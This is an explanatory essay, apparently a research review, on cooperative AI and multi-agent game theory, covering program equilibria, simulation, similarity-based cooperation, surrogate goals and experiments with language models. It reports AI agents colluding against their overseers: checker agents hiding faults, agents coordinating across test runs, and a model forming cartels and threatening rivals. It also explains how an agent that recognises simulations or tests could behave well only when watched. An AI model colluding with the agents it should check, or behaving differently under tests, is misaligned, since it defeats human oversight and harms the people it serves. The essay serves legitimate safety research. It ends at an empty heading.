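The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is about large numbers of agents that different parties deploy on shared infrastructure. Game theory is not one of its four areas, although a game theorist could readily apply under commitment or agent networks. The full text cites Conitzer and Oesterheld among the earlier work it builds on, but mainly credits three recent papers from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself. Reviewers ask whether companies would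 do the work anyway for commercial reasons. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also invites projects on multi-agent security, and its total budget is $4.5–5.5 million a year.

Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, becomes the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). She trained in public policy and business. In its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the foundation asked for someone to find a wider range of donors. It also warned that its research priorities, and even its understanding of what cooperative AI means, might have to change because agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected.

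### Cooperation against outsiders

A group that cooperates well can harm outsiders, as a price-fixing cartel harms its customers. AI agents that become better at cooperating could likewise work together against the people they are supposed to serve. For example, an agent assigned to check another could agree with it to hide a fault. People who worry about this may doubt that a charity should fund work to improve AI's cooperative abilities at all.

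Dafoe and colleagues raised the problem themselves and added a second one, coercion. An agent that understands what others want can also find their weaknesses, and if it can commit to a promise, it can also commit to a threat. Cooperation often depends on punishment too, so it may be hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to punish.

They answered with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall, and they gave three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and if nearly everyone gains the ability, the benefits should often outweigh the harm to those left out. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, much as two chess players who train equally hard end up where they started. Third, in the history of life and of human societies, larger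 cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic ones.

The first two reasons depend on the ability being widely shared, and the paper states that the strength of the first depends on the context. AI agents may not meet this condition. If they learn to coordinate with one another faster than people learn to coordinate with or supervise them, people will have no matching gain to offset the agents' skill at coercion. The historical argument is even less reassuring, because a structure can outcompete its rivals without being good for its members or its neighbours.

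By 2025 the foundation counted collusion among the main dangers of multi-agent AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report the foundation published, sorts failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), the foundation's post of August 2026, discusses three later examples. In one, a company meant to test agents independently, but they coordinated with each other and attacked another company. In another, agents that a government institute was testing coordinated across runs. In the third, human attackers divided a harmful campaign into innocent-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents.

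Anderson concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. He also argues that reducing one kind of failure can increase another, because making agents more deferential risks collusion and making them more stubborn risks conflict. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a lead agent helped make them defer to the group in the first incident. Yet when Anthropic trained its model Claude to stand up to hostile agents, Claude formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared from a later version after Anthropic removed the training responsible.

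Anderson acknowledges that the evidence has limits. In the first incident, the company had switched off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. The agents that found the shared channel had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it created it. The incidents also do not show that research on cooperative AI made anything worse. Anderson thinks the coordination probably came from the companies' own training, which suggests that agents will learn to coordinate whether or not a charity pays for the research. That weakens the case for simply stopping such research and gives funders more reason to spend the money on detection and control.

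In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation described its mission as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. It still uses that phrase, but its 2026 job advertisement also mentions understanding and controlling the extent to which AI systems cooperate. Two of its new fellows are working on covert coordination. One is studying the circuits inside models that make it possible, and the other is planting decoy agents to draw out collusion. The foundation's *New Memo* (2026), based on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, calls for standard agent IDs, tests for collusion, and continuous monitoring with automatic containment.

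Researchers have also begun to measure collusion. *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, gives the agents a joint task with a known best outcome and measures how far the result falls short when some of them form a coalition with its own aims. This catches more than reading the agents' messages does, because agents can collude without saying so or talk about colluding without acting on it.

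A measure of this kind needs somebody to say in advance what the group ought to achieve. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour, and lists distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem. Studying the agents' abilities alone will not solve it, because both depend on the same skills. The paper also lists other difficulties in adapting rules against human cartels to AI agents. It may be impossible to tell which agent started a pattern of coordination, and punishing an agent may achieve little because people can easily copy or modify it.

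Dafoe and his co-authors had hoped to find abilities that help cooperation more than they help coercion. One of their candidates was the ability to make joint commitments, such as contracts, because anyone can refuse a contract that would leave them worse off. A party that can make commitments on its own can use them to threaten others. Joint commitments offer less protection against collusion, since the members of a cartel would willingly sign a contract with each other.

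## Cooperation between agents that can read or simulate each other

FOCAL's game theory research follows an agenda that Conitzer and Oesterheld presented at the AAAI conference in 2023. The agenda covers how AI agents could come to cooperate, including in ways possible only for software that others can copy, read and run.

The best-known explanation of cooperation among humans is repetition. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. (This is the earlier game with one point subtracted from every payoff.) If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. When the players meet repeatedly, each can resolve to defect forever once the other has defected. A defector then gains 3 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is at least as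 good as long as each round counts at least a third as much as the one before.

Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that this is enough. They point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation through repetition can also be brittle. Conitzer and a colleague had modelled players who hear of each other's defections through a social network. In their model, as conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to nobody.

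### Programs that compare or analyse code

Suppose AI systems with public source code manage two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units, although each would get 40,000 if both gave to the climate.

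In a program game, the two players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program reads the other's source code and then picks an action. In a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, neither player gains by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Bob submits this program in the game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, Alice gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 0 by submitting any other. She doesn't need to decide how to reason about copies of herself, because her choice of program directly affects what Bob's program does.

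This equilibrium is fragile because the programs compare text. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. The two funds' AIs would probably have different code anyway, since each would need information about its own town.

A program can instead search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If two such programs can search through long enough proofs, each finds the proof it needs and both cooperate. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, even though each program cooperates only after proving that the other will. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* using Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They note that the search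 would be impractical to run.

### Simulating the opponent

It is easier to run the opponent's program and see what it does. The difficulty is that two programs that both do this never finish, because each keeps starting the other. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which works as follows:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program and let it play against this one.
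3. Do whatever the opponent did in that run.

When FairBot plays against itself, the first program may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each step, the current program cooperates with probability ε without starting another simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that action, so both players cooperate and get a payoff of 2.

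To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits FairBot and Alice submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Bob's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, since it either cooperates outright or copies a run of Alice's program. Alice gets 3 whenever Bob's program cooperates and pays 1 whenever hers does, so her average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

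Alice gets 3ε if she always defects and 2 if she always cooperates. When ε is below 2/3, her expected payoff increases with her probability p of cooperating, so she does best by always cooperating. At exactly 2/3, every p gives her 2, and above 2/3 she does best by always defecting. FairBot is therefore an equilibrium strategy for ε up to 2/3.

The choice of ε is a trade-off between protection and computing time. The length of the chain here counts the program that starts it:

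| ε | Payoff to a program that always defects | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |

FairBot never compares text, so the two players can write it in different ways. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that it also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a different kind of program, one that searches for proofs.

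This approach does not extend easily to larger groups. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains, programs of this type can run only one simulation each without risking infinite recursion. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. At ε = 0.1, each would start 1.8 simulations on average, and the simulations could multiply forever.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by submitting FairBot against a program that always defects. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms usually end up defecting in program games, as they do in repeated games. Designers can use the theory to identify programs that would sustain cooperation if both sides submitted them, but a learning agent may never find one by itself.

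### When simulation costs money

FairBot assumes that both programs can run each other for free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let only one player simulate, and at a price. Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox first. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

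| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away in every equilibrium. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which Bobble tells its AI to defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. Some defection has to remain, because Alice would stop paying for simulations if Bobble never cheated.

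If the price falls to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time and Alice gains $23,750. She simulates as often as before, because that frequency makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The new equilibrium disappears at prices above $20,000. The equilibrium in which Alice expects to be cheated and walks away exists at every positive price.

Kovařík and his co-authors proved a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the second player could visibly commit to an action first. Then, except in some games with tied payoffs, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

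Outside such trust games, simulation can do harm. In a zero-sum game, it can never help the player being simulated. Simulation can also hurt the simulator. In one example, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if neither can see the other's move in advance. If the simulator can see the other player's move, it will adapt to it, and the other player can exploit this to get 2 and leave the simulator with 1.

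The ability to simulate another player can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, and the second would protect her share with a four-letter password. The first won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess would send him to jail. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

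The analysis takes the view of the people who instruct the agents. An AI that decides for itself must also consider whether it is in the real game or in a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that an AI that has just received money in a trust game has a reason to return some of it, because the other player may only be testing it. This reason is stronger when a test is more likely. Suppose the other player simulates the AI once with probability 1/2 and otherwise never. Some philosophers say that when the AI is about to act, it should assign probability 1/2 to the case where no simulation is run. Others say 1/3, because an AI that is simulated faces the decision twice. Roughly speaking, the 1/2 answer leads to good decisions when combined with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what copies do. The 1/3 answer works with causal decision theory,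 which counts only what the choice causes.

### Cooperation from a similarity score

Agents will rarely be able to read each other completely, but they may know that they are alike, for example because their developers used the same code base. Oesterheld, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and two colleagues studied this weaker kind of transparency in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022; NeurIPS 2023). In their model, each player submits a policy, which receives a single, possibly noisy number measuring how different the two policies are.

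In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

Suppose Alice lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9 to defect a little more often. The gap of 0.1 now counts against her policy as well as Bob's. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Alice's policy defects 20% of the time, which saves her 0.2, but Bob's now defects 10% of the time, so she loses 0.3. She is worse off overall, so the two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium.

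How often the players can cooperate depends on the shape of the noise. If cooperating gives the other player only 2 and the noise follows a normal distribution, the players cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium of this kind.

The paper also proves that a similarity signal can sustain every outcome that full transparency can, namely any that gives each player at least what the opponent cannot prevent them from getting. This result is limited because the designer can choose the signal, and the proof uses one that shows no difference only if both players have submitted exactly the intended policies. That makes it as fragile as comparing code. A second theorem shows that, under more natural measures of difference, the best equilibrium in symmetric games like this one is unique and treats both players equally, which makes it easier for the players to settle on the same equilibrium.

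The paper's learning experiments show that cooperation is hard to reach. When two policies started at random and took turns training to respond as well as possible to each other, they generally ended up defecting. The researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which a policy learned to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against random policies. With this stage added, the same alternating training found partly cooperative equilibria. Both developers would therefore have to prepare their agents for cooperation beforehand.

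### Experiments with language models

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models respond to such scores. They told nine models, mostly inexpensive ones, that their similarity to the other player was between 0% and 100%, giving a specific figure each time, and asked for a move in a prisoner's dilemma. They sampled each setting ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at a score of 80%, and never cooperated at a score of 100%.

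In the 2022 theory, a policy that defects more changes the score, and the opponent reacts. In this experiment, the score is fixed before the models choose, so defecting does not affect the opponent. A model that reasons causally should therefore defect even when the score is 100%. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way. Other models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which is evidential reasoning. Kundu and colleagues formalized this idea in a model that predicts full cooperation in their main game when the probability is above 50%.

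Many models also relied on meaningless scores. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely treated it as noise, and even their cooperation rates sometimes reached 100%.

The researchers then computed real scores for pairs of models from their answers to existing tests. Either they applied a formula, usually the share of answers on which two models agreed, or they let the models judge each other's answers and explanations. This table shows the average payoffs that followed, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation 2:

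| Test behind the score | Score from a formula | Score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models gave different answers on the exam, but after reading each other's explanations they judged themselves to be similar, so they cooperated. An agent could presumably exploit this by writing explanations that sound familiar.

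Other experiments had models read and write programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, as FairBot does. The task also didn't test whether models could predict how a program responds to defection, which is what a player most needs to know.

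In a second experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of a game. They then saw each other's code and payoffs and wrote new programs, for ten cycles in all. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more but did not substantially outscore them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex game where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

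These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs played repeated games, in which programs can cooperate without reading any code. The programs read their opponent's code much less after the first cycle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents replaced this kind of analysis with simple strategies such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

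### Reading code and believing it

All of this theory assumes that the code an agent reads or runs is the code it will face. Kovařík and his co-authors acknowledge that the other side could supply fake source code, or change the program after sharing it. Sharing real code may also reveal trade secrets or, as in the password example, the information an opponent needs to steal from the agent. A trusted third party would probably have to confirm which program is running.

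A list of a neural network's weights does not show what the network will do. Another network could in principle learn to read the weights, but for two networks to read each other, at least one would need an input as large as its own set of weights. Successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports no known case of general-purpose models learning with full access to each other.

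Simulation looks more practical, since one can run a network without understanding it. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the software around the model, so a simulator needs those too, and it must keep the agent from noticing that it is being simulated. Suppose an agent playing against FairBot at ε = 0.1 recognises simulations some of the time and never mistakes the real game for one. It cooperates when it recognises a simulation and defects otherwise. If it recognises more than about 63% of simulations, it earns more than 2 on average, and FairBot is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

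Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general limit. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, transparency adds no new outcomes to the original game's equilibria without randomisation. The same limit applies to behavioural tests if an agent can tell them from real use, because it can then behave well in the tests and differently everywhere else.

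Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs incomplete information about their opponents, in the same game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent with certainty. Programs that required 80% certainty before cooperating always defected in equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 for programs that required only 50% certainty, or 0.07 under another measure of how similar two programs are. Programs that required complete certainty needed a transparency of 1. These thresholds depend on the researchers' choice of eight programs, none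 of which was a language model.

In the main application Duclaux and colleagues have in mind, this cooperation is collusion between an AI and another AI assigned to check it. Developers would then want to keep the agents below the threshold by limiting what each can learn about the other.

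## Reducing the cost of conflict between agents: safe Pareto improvements

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can foresee mutual defection, so a deal to cooperate is clearly good for both. In many conflicts, the two sides don't agree on what will happen without a deal. If each expects the other to back down, neither will accept a compromise, and they may end up in a fight that both would have preferred to avoid. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions principals give their delegates that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played under the original instructions.

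### Why capable agents might still fight

War destroys value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. Clifton (2020) reviewed why rational parties might still fail to reach one, beginning with three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon: the sides have private information, they cannot commit to honouring a settlement, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide. The review appears in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small group outside academia that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

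Clifton thinks indivisible stakes are the least plausible of the three. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, a war would cost each 20, and both agree that the first would win with probability 0.6. Fighting has an expected value of 40 for the first country and 20 for the second. If they instead run a trusted simulation of the war and give the territory to the simulated winner, the expected values are 60 and 40.

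Private information can prevent this deal. If each country has secret reasons to think it would win 80% of the time, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Telling each other what they know may not help, because each gains by exaggerating its strength.

Conflict can also start when neither side has private information. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In Clifton's version, each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which only the other swerves, and they crash if both play for the one they prefer. In a third equilibrium, each drives on with probability 1/10, so they crash in one game in a hundred on average.

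In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. Both therefore want to do it early, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash. Clifton worries about such commitment races between AI systems, which might bind themselves to carry out a threat before checking what the other side has done. Transparency can help an agent notice the other's commitment in time, but it also makes committing more attractive, because a commitment has little effect if the other side can't see it.

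### From a research group to a university lab

Caspar Oesterheld worked on this problem at the Center on Long-Term Risk before he joined Vincent Conitzer at Duke. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, he proposed a way to make threats less harmful in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the idea on a blog in 2017 and named it "surrogate goals". Oesterheld and Conitzer then developed the idea into a general theory, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

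The collaboration continued after both men moved to Carnegie Mellon. Clifton and Conitzer advised on a 2026 study of surrogate goals in language models, which the Center on Long-Term Risk partly funded. Safe Pareto improvements are now one of the center's two research streams, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

### The Demand Game

The main example in Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do, and trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. These are the payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

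| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, which form a game of Chicken in which the countries go to war if both make demands. The parliaments don't know how their commissions will play it.

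The two parliaments could order both commissions to refrain, which gives each country a payoff of 1. But if Aliceland's parliament believes Bobbesia would have backed down, it expects a payoff of 2 without the deal. Bobbesia's parliament may believe that Aliceland would have backed down.

The safe improvement has two parts. The parliaments forbid both commissions to raise an army. They also tell them to treat two unarmed demands as if they were a war, scoring −3 each, although this outcome is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions then play for these scores:

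| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the armed game, so the commissions have the same reasons to demand or refrain as before. If they make the same choices, the countries get:

| Commissions' choices | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
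| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions leave neither country worse off in any row. If the probability of war was w, each country gains 4w on average, and the parliaments can tell without estimating w that this is never negative. For example, in the armed game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands with probability 1/4. War then has a probability of 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

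The artificial score of −3 is necessary. If the commissions used the real payoffs, each would do better by making an unarmed demand than by refraining, whatever the other side did. Both would always demand and each country would get 1, so a country that would have got 2 without the change would be worse off.

Each parliament also tells its commission to follow its instructions only if the other parliament has issued matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A country that cheats can then get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe improvement can be made a program equilibrium in this way if each player expects at least as much from the original game as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

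### What the proof assumes about delegates

The proof needs two assumptions about how delegates play:

- They never choose an action that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other action is better whatever the opponent does. Removing such an action from the game doesn't change how they play.
- If two games have no dominated actions and are isomorphic, delegates play them in corresponding ways. Games are isomorphic if, after renaming the actions, each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of those in the other, plus a constant.

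Neither assumption requires delegates to play well, or even to reach an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with delegates who look up their moves in books. Each book has one page with a recommended move for every type of game without dominated actions. Two delegates may have different books that lead them into war every time, but they still satisfy both assumptions if they always use the same page for isomorphic games.

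The first assumption usually fails if the delegates can make binding commitments of their own, delegate further, or play the game repeatedly. This is a serious restriction because AI agents that can commit are the ones likely to enter commitment races.

One can criticise the second assumption because names can affect how people play. People often coordinate on an option that stands out, and a commission might make bolder demands when no soldiers are involved. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the game, in which case the two games may no longer be equivalent. This protects the theorem but makes it apply to fewer real conflicts.

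### Finding improvements

Deciding whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every game. Removing the dominated actions, which comes first, is easy. The hard part is matching the remaining actions with actions of the original game so that every outcome becomes at least as good for everyone. If the players have m actions between them and l remain after the removal, the search takes on the order of m^l steps. In the Demand Game that is 8^4, or 4,096, but the number grows quickly as more actions remain.

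Deciding whether a strict improvement exists becomes easy if delegates can play with tokens. They write "demand" or "refrain" on paper, and the principals have agreed in advance which real outcome follows each pair of notes. If both delegates write "demand", for example, both countries might refrain. Given the outcomes that could occur by default, the decision takes polynomial time, because it only requires checking whether any of them is inefficient.

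However, requiring safety rules out some improvements that would benefit both principals on average. In another of the paper's examples, the delegates might be equally likely to reach outcomes worth (4, 0) and (0, 4), so each principal gets 2 on average. An available outcome worth (3, 3) would be better for both on average, but no safe improvement can deliver it, because whoever would have got 4 would lose a point.

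Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to the token method. In one scheme, two players of Chicken sell a security to an outside investor. A crash would give each player −9, while every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The scheme works as follows:

1. The players agree to use tokens instead of driving.
2. If both tokens say "dare", they carry out a harmless outcome worth 6 in total and pay the investor 24. This leaves each of them at −9, as a crash would.
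3. Otherwise, they get the usual payoffs and the investor gets nothing.
4. The investor pays for the security before play, and the players share the price.

An investor who expects each player to dare one time in six values the security at 24/36, or about 0.67. If the investor pays that much and is right about how they play, the players' average total payoff rises from about 5.33 to 6. Their incentives to dare or swerve are unchanged, but nobody crashes. The scheme requires that payoffs can be transferred like money and the investor can't influence play.

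Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods. These frequencies are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often the methods will help in real conflicts, because the payoffs in real conflicts are not random.

### Surrogate goals

Some safe improvements require only one side to change its instructions. One example is surrogate goals, which make threats less harmful. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Alice and Bob both lose.

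Bob can instead make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses, she burns the $100 and Bob's business is unharmed. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann called the added goal a "honeypot".

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a formal example of a one-sided improvement. Two robots share a resource that the second one manages, and each also chooses between two projects. By default, the first robot steals from the resource and the second restricts its access. The first robot's owner forbids stealing, after which the second robot does best by granting free access. Everyone gains, whichever projects the robots choose:

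| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Payoffs with stealing and restricted access | Payoffs with honest use and free access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

The first owner also tells her robot to score the new outcomes with its old payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 4, so it has the same reasons to choose each project as before. The second robot needs no new instructions, because its payoff rises by 1 in every row.

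An owner with this power could simply commit her robot to honest work on project 2, which she prefers, and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may resist such pressure, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation. It has less reason to resist a change that also benefits it.

### Why the other side should respect the change

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares whether money is burned, and an agent's goals are hard to inspect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. In the Demand Game, a country could see whether the other had raised an army, but not whether the other country's commission really scored two unarmed demands at −3.

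Even if Alice believes Bob, she has no reason to prefer one threat to the other when both cost the same and work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about advertisements. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, his agent will refuse more of the threats that can hurt him.

Bob may also not know what each threat costs her, as Baumann wrote in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. A rival who would win customers through the advertisements prefers that threat, while one who fears a libel suit would rather burn money. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, explains that this uncertainty makes it hard both to draw threats towards the surrogate goal and to leave the threatener neither better nor worse off.

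People may make more threats if the surrogate threat is easier to carry out. Burning one's own money, for example, is less likely to bring legal trouble than spreading false rumours. Whether Bob still gains depends on how often his agent gives in. Suppose Bob loses 100 if his agent gives in and 200 if Alice runs a campaign against him, and Alice always carries out a threat that his agent refuses. If the agent gives in 30% of the time, Bob loses an average of 170 from an ordinary threat and 30 from a surrogate threat. He would be worse off overall only if threats became more than five times as common. But if the agent always gives in, the surrogate goal doesn't reduce his losses, and he loses another 100 with every additional threat.

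### Tests on language models

An agent that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it, and then Alice has no reason to use the surrogate. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

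The researchers compared a prompt explaining surrogate goals, fine-tuning, and a method with three separate steps:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If so, it rewrites the message as an ordinary threat.
3. In a new context, with no mention of surrogate goals, it answers the rewritten message.

The model that answers gets no indication that the threat was harmless, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it responds as it would to an ordinary threat. The team also tried a version with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

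Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. It changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was about 9 points with fine-tuning and more than 10 with the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

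These results show that a model can imitate its usual response to a threat, but the test was easier than real bargaining. Models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers had written every threat in advance, so no opponent had to decide whether to target the surrogate goal. Some models initially never gave in, and some gave in to pointless threats, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas, so the team had to adjust its prompts before testing. The models were also old, since the team had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years before the paper appeared.

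### Agreeing on an improvement

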